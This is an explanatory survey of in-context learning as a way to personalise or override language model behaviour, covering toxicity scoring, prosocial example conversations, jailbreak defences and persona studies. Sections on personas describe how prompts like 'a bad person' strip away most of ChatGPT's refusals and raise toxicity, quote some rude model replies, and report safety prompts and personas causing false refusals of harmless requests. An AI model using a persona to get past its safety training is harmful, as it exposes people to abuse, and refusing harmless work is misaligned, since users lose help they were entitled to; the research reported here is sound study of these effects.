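# In-Context Learning as a Way to Personalise and Override Language Model Behaviour

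## How text in the prompt changes what a language model does

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and predicts again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that are set in training and stay fixed while the model answers, and on the prompt, which is all the text the model has before it begins its answer. So a person who cannot change the weights can still change the model's behaviour, sometimes a great deal, by changing the prompt. A few added lines can make a chatbot politer or much ruder, fit a content filter to one user's taste, or get a model to name a different president.

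In-context learning is the process by which a model adapts to examples or information in its prompt, with no change to its weights. It costs almost nothing compared with training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that someone with a smartphone can do it to a commercial model running in the cloud. People can just as easily use it to change the model's behaviour in ways its developer would not welcome.

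### Where default behaviour comes from

Most of what a model can do comes from pretraining, in which a training program goes through a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that came next. This process also stores facts in the weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, trivia questions without giving it any documents to consult. It answered 64.3% of them correctly from an instruction alone. This stored knowledge, which papers often call "parametric knowledge", can repeat errors in the training text and doesn't cover anything after the text's cut-off date.

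Pretraining alone does not produce a model that does what its user asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, and it replied with three more story assignments. That is a reasonable prediction about web pages, since a page with one writing exercise probably has others.

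Their remedy had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote demonstrations, meaning worked examples of a request and a good answer to it, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The set covered about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings.
3. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the first model's weights towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

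Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to follow requests. InstructGPT is GPT-3 after instruction tuning and then training on human preferences. Raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but in only 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt with examples, so the prompt alone produced some of the improvement that the training did.

Together, these stages give a model its default behaviour, which is what it does when the prompt contains only a question. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. Anthropic is confident that this explains an important part of how assistants behave, but much less sure that it is the whole explanation. If the theory is roughly right, the other characters are still in the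 weights, and a prompt might bring one of them out.

### In-context learning defined

The standard notation is short. Let $x$ be the input the model has to deal with, $y$ a possible answer, and $C = \{(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_k, y_k)\}$ a set of $k$ demonstrations. In-context learning is prediction from

$$P(y \mid x, C),$$

the probability of the answer given both the input and the demonstrations. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, use this form and illustrate it with sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a sentence is favourable or not. A template turns each pair into ordinary text. With three demonstrations, the whole prompt might be:

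> Sentence: The soup was cold and nobody apologised. Sentiment: negative
>
> Sentence: We stayed until closing time. Sentiment: positive
>
> Sentence: I would like my money back. Sentiment: negative
>
> Sentence: Best bread in the city. Sentiment:

The last line is $x$, and the three lines above it are $C$. Without $C$, "Best bread in the city" could be followed by almost anything, such as an address, a price or another review. $C$ gives the model the task, the format and the two permitted answers, which makes "positive" by far the most likely next word.

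Fine-tuning, or ordinary further training, changes the model's weights from $\theta$ to $\theta + \Delta\theta$, so every later answer to every user comes from $P_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(y \mid x)$. With in-context learning, the weights stay at $\theta$ and answers come from $P_{\theta}(y \mid x, C)$, so deleting the context $C$ fully restores the original behaviour.

The term "in-context learning" comes from the GPT-3 paper, in which Brown and colleagues described two nested loops. In the outer loop, pretraining, the weights change and the model learns a broad set of skills. In the inner loop, which they called in-context learning, the model applies those skills to the task in a single prompt. They credited earlier work on GPT-2, a smaller predecessor, with first trying the approach. They tested GPT-3 "zero-shot" (an instruction and no demonstrations), "one-shot" (one demonstration) and "few-shot"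 (usually 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as fitted in its 2,048-token context window). On the trivia questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% zero-shot to 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The gap between zero-shot and few-shot results also tended to widen as models got bigger, which suggested that larger models make better use of the information in the prompt.

Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from its demonstrations or only recognises one from pretraining. (One later account treats each example as evidence, weighed by Bayes' rule.) As *Nested Learning* (2025) observes, their definition of in-context learning covered natural-language instructions as well as examples, whereas later work often narrowed it to what one type of network does with demonstrations. The broader definition is more useful here, because people who want to change a model's behaviour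 rarely use demonstrations alone.

### What people put in the prompt, and why

An instruction specifies what the model should do, such as be respectful, answer in French, or keep the answer under two paragraphs. A demonstration is a finished example from which the model has to infer what to do. A prompt can easily combine the two, and *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Zhang, Zhang and Mi, 2025) includes both the task description and the demonstrations in its definition of in-context learning.

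A persona is a character or person that the model is told, or led, to answer as. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) assigned personas with a fixed template that began "Speak exactly like", followed by a name such as Muhammad Ali, and then asked for that person's style and choice of words. They placed it in the system prompt, the text a developer uses to govern a whole conversation. A persona is a very compressed instruction, because the model fills in the unlisted behaviours from whatever its weights hold about the name.

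A prompt can also state a fact. Zheng and colleagues put a line beginning "New Fact:" before a question to test whether the model would answer from that line or from its stored knowledge. Their full method adds demonstrations of how to treat such facts, so one prompt can contain several kinds of text.

People use this text for two different purposes. One is personalisation, which fits a model's behaviour to one user or group rather than to everyone. In the system that Zhang and colleagues built, a user who is tired of a certain kind of post gives the filter an example or a definition of it, and the filter starts blocking such posts for that user only. There is no single correct setting for all users.

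Overriding a model means making it answer from the prompt instead of from what it learned in training. For example, a model whose training text stops before January 2021 would say that the president of the United States is Donald Trump. If the prompt includes "New Fact: The president of the US is Joe Biden" and the override works, the model says Biden. This disagreement between the prompt and the model's stored knowledge is called a knowledge conflict. The prompt in this example became correct in January 2021, but the override would work the same way if the prompt named someone who had never held the office.

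Personalising a model's behaviour and overriding it can overlap. A user who asks a chatbot for coarse language is personalising it, and may also be overriding its training to avoid such language.

### How researchers score toxicity

Showing that a prompt made a model ruder requires measuring rudeness across thousands of outputs. For most of the past decade, researchers have done this with Perspective API, a free online service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. It takes a short text and returns a toxicity score, which is a classifier's estimate from 0 to 1. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive somebody out of the conversation. The service also gives separate scores for attributes such as insults, threats, profanity and identity attacks.

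The usual test material is *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). The researchers scored sentences from a large collection of web text for toxicity, took 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, and cut all 100,000 in half. The first half serves as the prompt, and a model writes the rest. They counted a text as toxic if it scored 0.5 or higher, which made about 22,000 of the prompts toxic and about 77,000 non-toxic. Each model continued each prompt 25 times. The researchers reported the average of the highest toxicity score in each batch of 25, and how often a batch contained at least one toxic continuation.

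In 25 attempts per prompt, GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the toxic prompts and 50% of the harmless ones. Even a low rate of toxicity per attempt can lead to a figure as high as 50%, because a model that produces a toxic continuation only 2.7% of the time on a given prompt has an even chance of doing so at least once in 25 tries. Worst-case figures rise with the number of tries, so a study that draws five outputs per prompt, as Deshpande and colleagues did for part of theirs, cannot be compared directly with one that draws 25.

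Ouyang and colleagues ran InstructGPT on the same material. With an instruction to be safe and respectful, InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without the instruction, the advantage disappeared, and human raters found the same pattern. With an instruction to be toxic, InstructGPT's outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's. On this measure, then, the training made the model better at following instructions in the prompt, whether to be respectful or toxic, but did little to reduce toxicity when there was no such instruction.

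Gehman and colleagues treated the scores as probabilities because Jigsaw had calibrated the classifier. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a half-toxic collection of comments, unlike any real forum. If a score of 0.7 correctly meant a 70% chance of toxicity in that even mixture, it would imply a chance of only about 3% in a forum where 1.5% of comments are toxic. A score of 0.9 also indicates greater confidence than 0.6 that a comment is toxic, not greater severity.

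The classifier has also changed without notice. Hartmann and colleagues cite a rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts with a later version of the service, which cut the number of prompts labelled toxic by 49% and changed the ranking of 37 models on a well-known benchmark. Part of an apparent improvement between two studies may therefore come from a change in the classifier. Soon nobody will be able to check, because Perspective API will close after 31 December 2026, with no help for users in moving to another tool, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million texts so that at least a fixed record survives.

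For conversation, though, the service's most serious weakness is that it scores each text by itself. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, had two groups of people judge the same 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the previous comment and the thread's title. Seeing the context changed the judgement for 13 comments (5.2%), of which nine became toxic and four became non-toxic. One of their hard cases is "Great argument!", which seems pleasant on its own but replies to a comment calling somebody "inherently stupid".

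The figures of thirteen comments and 5% are small, but they come from randomly chosen Wikipedia comments. Chatbot replies are a harder case because each one answers something. If a user writes a hateful paragraph and the model replies "I completely agree", the reply alone contains nothing for a classifier to flag. Classifiers also make the opposite mistake. Hartmann and colleagues describe them marking down people who argue *against* hate speech, and over-flagging African-American English and harmless sentences that name an identity, such as "I am a gay man".

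Scoring machine-written text adds some error. Gehman and colleagues compared the scores with their own judgement on 100 human documents and 100 GPT-2 outputs, and found 88% agreement on the human text and 80% on GPT-2's. People also disagree with one another. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), 85% of comments drew some disagreement among participants. A single score for everyone averages out these differences, which is a fair argument for personalisation.

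### Four questions to ask of any such change

To tell how far added text changes a model's behaviour, researchers need a baseline, normally the same model on the same inputs without that text, and a measure that can detect the change.

A prompt should change a model's behaviour in the intended cases and no others. Zheng and colleagues divide this into generalisation and specificity. If the prompt gives a new fact about the American president, the model should apply it to other wordings of the question (generalisation), but its answers about the president of Russia should not change (specificity). The same test applies to a filter or a persona, so a user who unblocks swearing should not also get spam.

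The change lasts at most as long as the text that caused it remains in the prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes in-context learning as suffering from "long-term memory loss", since a new conversation starts again from the weights unless somebody puts the text back. Only an experiment can show whether the effect lasts through a long conversation when the text is still there.

A model that follows its prompt perfectly will also follow a bad prompt, so it matters how much authority the text has. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives each instruction an authority level, depending on whether it comes from OpenAI, a developer or a user, and the higher level prevails when instructions conflict. These levels are less useful for judging whether a stated fact is true, or for deciding how to treat a handful of demonstrations with no indication of who chose them or why.

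## Making chatbot replies safer with example conversations

When users find a new way to get an abusive reply out of a chatbot, the usual fixes are slow because a developer has to collect more data and retrain either the model or the filter that screens its replies. *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety* (Meade, Gella and colleagues, 2023) tests a method that needs no training. Before each reply, the method adds to the prompt a few conversations in which somebody answers a nasty remark well. The paper particularly targets chatbots that bring up toxic material themselves and chatbots that go along with a user who does.

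The study is now mainly of historical interest. It used OPT and LLaMA, two families of pretrained models from Meta, and Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained further on ChatGPT's answers. Most of the experiments ran on OPT. Nobody had trained OPT to be polite, so if it replies politely once the prompt includes the examples, the examples are probably the reason.

### Choosing the examples

The examples came from *ProsocialDialog* (2022), a collection in which one speaker says something rude, unethical or dangerous and the other gives constructive feedback based on a social rule that fits the case. ("Prosocial" behaviour is behaviour that benefits other people or society.) This gave Meade and colleagues a pool of about 42,000 conversations, far too many for one prompt. A retriever, which is a search program, therefore picked up to ten of them for each new conversation. They compared three main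 retrievers:

- Random retrieval makes a fresh draw from the pool each time and ignores the new conversation.
- BM25, a ranking formula from search engines, scores each stored conversation by the words it shares with the new one. Rare words count for more than common ones.
- Dense retrieval uses a second neural network to turn every conversation into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning, and picks the closest ones.

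If a user writes "Women can't drive", BM25 searches for conversations containing "women" and "drive", and might return one about a long drive home. Dense retrieval can find "Girls should stay off the road", which shares no words with the user's message.

The prompt is plain text. Each example opens with the line "A conversation between two persons" and labels the speakers Person 1 and Person 2. The examples start with the best match and are followed by the new conversation. The prompt ends right after the label of the person whose turn it is, so the natural continuation is that person's reply. As before, the model predicts from $P(y \mid x, C)$, but the examples $C$ now depend on the input $x$. Methods for replacing stored facts also choose examples based on the input.

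### Results on DiaSafety

The hardest test was DiaSafety, a set of conversations that Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) compiled in *On the Safety of Conversational Models* to capture replies that are unsafe because of the remarks they answer. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (2025), which still uses the set, describes cases where a reply fails by simply complying with the user or staying neutral. Meade and colleagues had their models answer about 1,000 remarks from DiaSafety. Their main measure was a classifier that classifies the remark and reply together, unlike Perspective API, which scores each text alone.

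When the prompt contained no examples, the classifier rated 57.79% of replies from OPT-6.7B (6.7 billion weights) as safe. Ten random examples raised this to 68.31%, ten chosen by BM25 to 71.16%, and ten chosen by dense retrieval to 77.57%. On conversations held back from ProsocialDialog itself, adding more examples helped at every model size. The DiaSafety results were noisier, and BM25 was not clearly better than random choice across model sizes. The researchers suspect that a single remark gives a retriever too little to search with.

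They also tested three alternative methods on the same model. The first was fine-tuning on a mix of safe replies and ordinary conversations, because earlier work had found that training on safe replies alone made a model apologise too much.

The second, Self-Debias, comes from Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*. It computes the probabilities for the next word twice, once from the text $x$ as it stands and once with a line in front announcing that the text contains, say, a threat. That line makes threatening words more likely, so for such a word $w$ the difference

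$$\Delta(w) = p(w \mid x) - p(w \mid \text{announcement}, x)$$

is negative, and the method scales the word's probability down. Self-Debias therefore also works by adding text to a prompt, but it uses the text to find out which words to avoid.

Director, the third method, does need training. Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, gave a language model a second output that estimates, for every possible next token, whether the text would still be acceptable with that token added. The two outputs combine as

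$$P(x_t) = \frac{1}{Z}\, P_{\text{LM}}(x_t)\, P_{\text{class}}(\text{acceptable})^{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much the classifier counts and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. In their own test with toxic comments from Wikipedia, human judges found 107 of 150 Director replies safe, against 54 for the unmodified model.

Meade and colleagues got these results on DiaSafety:

| OPT-6.7B with | Safe (classifier) | Safe (Perspective) | Fits the conversation | Overlap between replies |
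|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 57.79% | 74.35% | 87.96% | 7.17 |
| Ten examples, dense retrieval | 77.57% | 89.33% | 87.03% | 12.48 |
| Fine-tuning | 74.23% | 94.53% | 73.50% | 4.29 |
| Self-Debias | 67.15% | 85.29% | 85.38% | 3.03 |
| Director | 79.82% | 97.53% | 72.01% | 7.96 |

On the main classifier, ten examples beat fine-tuning and came within 2.25 points of Director. That gap may overstate Director's advantage, because its training data included two of the three collections used to train the classifier. On two other toxicity classifiers, the examples scored slightly higher than Director, at 86.08% to 85.29% and 69.19% to 65.48%. Director and fine-tuning also did much worse than the examples on the automatic measure of whether a reply fits the conversation. When a user claimed that Chinese people will always cheat, Director's whole reply was "Your opinion is quite wrong", which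 is safe but gives the user little to respond to.

Perspective API scored replies generated with example conversations well below Director's and below those from fine-tuning. The researchers explain this by noting that a prosocial reply often discusses the offensive remark, and Perspective flags the reply because it scores it without the remark. That is plausible, and a simple list of offensive words ranked the methods in the same order. But the word list can't distinguish a reply that names an insult to object to it from one that is just rude, and some replies were rude. When one user wrote "You suck stupid tryhard", the model with ten examples replied "How dare you call yourself a tryhard?" and told the user to admit to being not very good at anything. The reply copied the scolding tone of the examples without correctly identifying who deserved it.

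The last column of the table shows Self-BLEU, which measures how much a model's replies repeat one another's wording. The examples raised it from 7.17 to 12.48, so the replies became more alike. With the larger OPT-30B on ProsocialDialog, random examples raised Self-BLEU at least as much as examples chosen by dense retrieval, which suggests that the similarity comes from copying the examples' common style rather than from their close match in topic.

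Raters mostly preferred the replies written with examples. For each of 150 DiaSafety remarks, three raters compared a reply from OPT-30B alone with one from OPT-30B plus ten examples. They judged the reply with examples more prosocial in 56.67% of cases and less prosocial in 14.44%, and the rest were ties. They also favoured it on engagingness (54.22% to 26.67%) and coherence (50.22% to 16.67%). Against BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta had built from OPT-30B with further training, partly on safe replies, OPT-30B with examples was preferred on prosociality by 61.56% to 11.33%. On ProsocialDialog, however, raters found plain OPT-30B more engaging than the version with examples, by 45.78% to 35.33%. This goes against the paper's summary that replies became safer without getting worse in other ways. The engagingness results are weak evidence either way, since the raters' agreement on that quality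 was only a little better than chance.

A safety measure also shouldn't make replies in harmless conversations worse. On about 1,000 everyday exchanges, ten example conversations raised the share of safe replies from OPT-6.7B from 83.20% to 89.86%. Automatic measures of quality stayed level or rose slightly, but no human raters checked these replies.

### Whether the content of the examples matters

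Random examples produced 10.5 of the 19.8 points that dense retrieval gained. Only their topics were random, and they still showed somebody responding decently to a nasty remark, so this result doesn't show that half the benefit comes from having any examples at all. Meade and colleagues tested that more directly by filling the prompt with ordinary conversations, which generally improved the replies less than safety examples did.

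They also scrambled the examples. Changing the order of the conversations made little difference. Swapping the safe replies among the ten conversations did not worsen the results, while shuffling all the remarks and replies together worsened them the most. The researchers concluded that the models may need only a surface pattern, roughly "an unsafe remark, then a decent answer". The swapping result is a little less striking because dense retrieval had picked ten conversations on similar subjects, so a swapped reply probably still made some sense.

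OPT-6.7B scored higher on DiaSafety when its prompt included ten random example conversations than when it included instructions. It scored 62.14% when told to be helpful and harmless, and 64.29% when given a relevant social rule. This result may be specific to OPT, since it had no instruction tuning.

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found a much clearer effect of mere presence, though on a very different fault. Tülu 3, an open model with public training data, sometimes rejects true statements. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it may answer that he did not invent it. The researchers traced this to about 250 training examples in the same format that correct false premises, such as one asking when James Watt invented the airplane.

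They then put example exchanges in front of the question. Some showed the model accepting a true premise, some showed it rejecting a true premise, and some had nothing to do with inventions. All three kinds, even the examples of rejection, led to fewer wrongful rejections than using no examples. Examples of acceptance helped more than examples of rejection, but ten examples of rejection still left fewer wrongful rejections than one example of acceptance.

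They guess that Tülu 3 learned the quirk from short, bare questions, so any text in front makes the prompt look less like the training data. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts to Claude models also greatly reduced failures of this general type. But those prompts describe the wanted behaviour at length, so the reduction could be due to either their content or their mere presence.

OPT's rudeness comes from web text of every sort, so it is probably not tied to one narrow format in this way. The Tülu 3 result is better read as a warning about experimental design. If a study compares good examples only with an empty prompt, researchers can't separate the effect of what the examples contain from the effect of adding any text at all. The comparison with ordinary conversations is therefore one of the more valuable parts of the 2023 paper, even though it appears only in an appendix.

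In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) tested four models with safety training on prompts containing harmful examples. Adding examples of ordinary helpfulness made two of the models refuse harmful requests more often and had little or no effect on the other two.

### Short conversations and a ready pool

The conversations in the 2023 experiments had at most two turns (a turn being one exchange between the speakers), but a chatbot can start giving unsafe replies much later, after a user has pressured it for a long time. The retriever runs before every reply, so the prompt always contains examples, but nobody tested whether they still work in a long hostile conversation. Running the retriever every time is also wasteful, because most remarks don't need it.

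The method requires an existing pool of good examples, but the pool can be small. When Meade and colleagues cut it from 42,304 conversations to ten, toxicity still fell substantially. Each prompt had room for ten conversations, so every prompt used the same ones, which suggests that a fixed set of examples can provide a good part of the benefit. URIAL, a later prompting method, also relies on a few fixed examples. Developers might not need people to write the examples. In *V-DEAL* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about videos, the system prompt contains eight safety demonstrations written by GPT-4.1.

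Whoever supplies the pool of example conversations also decides what counts as a good reply. Crowdworkers wrote the ProsocialDialog replies, and Meade and colleagues warn that people in other cultures may have different ideas of how a chatbot should behave. They add that the pool probably contains some unsafe replies, and the retriever cannot detect them.

### Models that already have safety training

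OPT had a lot of room to improve, whereas models with safety training already refuse most plainly harmful requests. The results from 2025 and 2026 on giving these models example conversations are much less encouraging.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round a model's safety training. Their system prompts either gave the model a role (a safe, helpful and harmless assistant) or set it a task (to give helpful, accurate and safe responses). They added either three refusals of harmful requests or three harmless exchanges, one of them about the capital of France, to these prompts.

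Across four models that answer directly, the three refusals raised the share of safe replies to a well-known set of harmful requests by an average of 2.2 points with the role prompt, but lowered it by 6.9 points with the task prompt. The harmless exchanges could also lower the share, in the worst case from 96.5% to 75.3% for one model. A fifth model, which reasons at length before it answers, got worse with every combination, by 4.9 to 15.9 points.

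The researchers recommend pairing examples with a role prompt, arguing that examples reinforce a role but draw the model's attention away from a task. The evidence for this is weak. Averaged over the four test sets, every combination was slightly negative, from −0.6 to −4.0 points, and results varied by more than that from case to case. They also used only one wording for each prompt, so wording could partly explain the difference between role and task prompts.

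*SafeCtrl-RL* (Orme, Yu and Tan, 2026) compares its own system with baselines that include a method that retrieves examples. That method's score averaged 0.293 over four models, compared with 0.305 with no safeguard. The score rose for two of the models and fell for the other two, including DeepSeek-R1. It is calculated by multiplying the sixth power of a reply's quality by the fourth power of its safety, so a perfectly safe reply with a quality of 0.8 scores only 0.26. The retrieved examples may therefore have lowered the quality of the replies without making them less safe.

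*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) reports that agents refuse fewer harmful requests once they can retrieve text, and that a safety prompt only partly reverses this. The paper suggests this is probably because instructions such as "search the web" push a model towards finishing the task.

Adding safety text to a prompt can also make a model refuse too many harmless requests. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, using rules instead of examples. A short reminder in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, raised its average score on safety tests from 68.90% to 84.21%, but also raised refusals of harmless requests from 5.07% to 12.71%. When the researchers added retrieved, detailed rules to the prompt, the models tended to match innocent questions to prohibited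 categories that didn't apply. Further training Qwen3-8B to look up the rules only when it needed them raised its safety score to 98.98% and lowered wrongful refusals to 4.33%.

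## How an assigned or implied persona changes toxicity and values

A persona can make a model's replies much ruder, even when the line that assigns it contains no rude words, though example conversations can make replies politer. The best-known evidence comes from Deshpande and colleagues (2023), who gave ChatGPT 90 personas through its system prompt, collected more than half a million outputs and scored them with Perspective API. They used the model OpenAI offered in March 2023, so their figures describe a system that is long out of date. But later researchers reused their personas and their design, which has weaknesses that affect how to interpret the results.

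### ChatGPT with 90 personas

Sixty-nine of the personas were public figures: dictators, politicians, journalists, businesspeople and athletes. Twelve were common names from six countries, and nine were bare descriptions such as "a good person" or "a bad person".

In the main test, the researchers asked ChatGPT to say something, usually something bad, about each of more than 120 targets, such as countries, religions, races and professions. They sampled five replies for each pair of persona and target and kept the highest toxicity score. In a separate test, ChatGPT continued 2,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, once each. The researchers also estimated how often the model would answer a request for toxic content rather than decline.

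| Persona | Toxicity about targets | Chance of answering | Toxicity of continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| A good person | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| Dictators (average of 15) | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Journalists (average of 12) | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Businesspeople (average of 6) | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.11 |

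The persona of "a bad person" raised average toxicity from 0.11 to 0.62 and the chance of an answer from 0.13 to 0.96. It removed nearly all the refusals as well as changing the tone.

"A bad person" is close to an instruction to be unpleasant, and InstructGPT had already shown that a model trained to follow instructions will follow that kind too. The results for named people are more surprising, because a name alone contains no instruction to be rude. Among male politicians, toxicity ranged from 0.13 for Nelson Mandela to 0.35 for Richard Nixon. Deshpande and colleagues asked an older OpenAI model how likely each persona was to be good or bad, and its "bad" ratings had a correlation of 0.7 with the toxicity scores. So ChatGPT seems to have based each character on what its training text implied about the name. This can be unfair to the real person. Speaking as Steve Jobs, ChatGPT called the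 European Union "nothing more than a bureaucratic nightmare", and the researchers warn that such invented opinions could be defamatory.

The personas also insulted some groups more than others. Averaged over all personas, toxicity towards races ranged from 0.10 for "African" to 0.29 for "Northern European". The researchers suspect that the people who rated ChatGPT's answers during training penalised insults to some groups more than insults to others. If so, part of the safety training still worked while the model was playing a persona.

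### How the design affects the figures

Most of the requests asked for something negative. When Deshpande and colleagues varied the wording, average toxicity across personas was 0.17 for "Say something about", 0.28 for "Say something bad about" and 0.32 for "Say something toxic about". Much of the toxicity was therefore a response to requests for negative content, but more than 8% of replies to the neutral wording still scored above 0.5.

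Keeping the highest of five scores also raises the figures, as worst-case scoring does on RealToxicityPrompts. It probably distorts the comparison with the default model too. Without a persona, ChatGPT declined most requests for something toxic, so its highest score came from fewer real answers than the highest score for "a bad person".

The continuation test avoids both problems because it used one output per opening and didn't ask for anything bad. The "a bad person" persona still raised toxicity from 0.09 to 0.42 in that test, which is strong evidence that the effect is real. The dictator personas raised it only to 0.16, so for famous names, most of the reported increase depended on a negative request, the scoring rule or both.

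### Newer models

In *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in Chinese, in a study first released in 2025. They translated the personas, dropped those that seemed inappropriate in a Chinese context, and tested Qwen-Turbo, Ernie 4.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and Hunyuan-Standard. Each model answered six kinds of request about 240 social groups, three times per combination, for a total of more than 1.4 million texts. For the bare descriptions, such as "a nasty person", they reported a ratio:

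$$r = \frac{\text{toxicity with the persona}}{\text{toxicity of the same model without it}},$$

with the request and the social group held constant. An $r$ of 1 means that the persona made no difference.

The effect varied widely between models. "Hateful" gave Qwen a median ratio of about 9.4 on requests for toxic content, and "nasty" gave DeepSeek ratios above 10 even on milder requests. Hunyuan mostly stayed between 1 and 1.3. Ernie had the highest ratio, above 40 for "dreadful", but its baseline was close to zero. Toxicity scores can't exceed 1, so a 40-fold increase requires a baseline of 0.025 or less, and a rise from 0.005 to 0.2 would be enough.

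Refusals explain part of the difference. Hunyuan refused close to half of a sample of requests on the first attempt, while DeepSeek refused about 7%. The researchers scored toxicity only when a model answered. They kept the highest score, as the 2023 study did, and used Perspective API, which Jigsaw originally developed for English. Comparisons within one model are more reliable than comparisons between models.

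Training against harmful output can also make a model bad at playing harmful characters. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had leading models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Another model scored the performances, starting from 5 points and deducting for each lapse from the character's listed traits. The average fell from 3.21 for moral paragons and 3.14 for flawed but good characters to 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop between adjacent levels was from flawed but good characters to egoists.

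The 2023 study measured toxicity, while Yi and colleagues measured how well models played villains, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. They found that models struggled most with deceit and manipulation, and often replaced them with crude aggression. A model that does this gets a low score for acting but could still get a high one for toxicity.

A persona can also make a model refuse harmless tasks. Plaza del Arco, Röttger and colleagues, in *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), gave models personas from various social groups and counted how often they refused such tasks, one of which was judging whether a text is offensive. These false refusals almost disappeared in the Llama 3 models and fell in newer versions of Qwen, but rose in Google's Gemma 2. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Alignment Floor* (2026), found that mild personas such as "be creative" had no measurable effect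 on how often Claude Sonnet flattered or gave in to users.

### Changes in stated values

A model can express different moral values without using rude language, so some researchers give persona-assigned models questionnaires designed for people. One of these, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, uses 30 questions to measure how much weight a person gives to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one persona raised models' average scores for authority and purity, another raised loyalty and fairness, and a third lowered all five. These three personas were chosen to illustrate large shifts, so they don't show the typical effect of a persona.

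Toxic personas have a more regular profile. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 answered the same questionnaire while playing eight toxic characters. Their scores for care and fairness were consistently low, even when loyalty, authority or purity reached the top of the scale. The models therefore produced something like a recognisable bad character, rather than just giving low answers to everything.

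In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested whether a persona gives a model the values that real people hold. They put 101 questions based on the World Values Survey to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. The prompt placed the user in a certain country, told the model to answer as somebody from there, or asked it to predict how people there would answer. Mentioning a country often changed the answers substantially, but not always towards those its people had given. Prediction worked best for three of the four models, so to learn what Nigerians think, it is probably better to ask a model to predict their answers than to ask it to answer as a Nigerian.

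### Personas fade in long conversations

Nearly all of these experiments stopped after one reply. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) ran conversations of over 100 rounds in which seven models played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. In some conversations the user interviewed the character, and in others the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon. At ten points in each conversation, the researchers tested the model with general instructions, harmful requests and questions about the character's personality.

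Over long conversations, models with an assigned persona drifted back towards their default behaviour, and they did so faster when the user wanted ordinary help. At the start, they were more likely to answer harmful requests than models without a persona, but most of that gap had closed by the end. Gemma 3, playing Lestat, gave a gruesome answer to a question about causing pain when it was the first question, but refused the same question after 102 rounds.

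The persona stayed in the system prompt throughout, and even the longest conversations fitted within the models' context windows, so an instruction can lose force while the model still has access to all of it. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the instruction. The persona faded less in larger models, but it still faded. This is reassuring when the persona is a villain such as Lestat, but it is a problem for a developer who has set up a tutor to ask questions instead of giving answers.

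### Personas implied by harmless facts

The personas so far all came from an explicit name or description, but in 2026 Kim, Berczi and Ududec showed that neither is necessary. They put biographical facts into a model's context as ordinary turns of conversation, with no instruction to play a character. Each fact is harmless and fits many people, but together they identify one person. For example, if the earlier turns have the model saying that it was born in Warsaw, moved to Paris to study, and married a fellow physicist, it may answer "Marie Curie" when asked its name. It may also go on to answer as her on subjects the facts didn't cover. The researchers call this persona induction.

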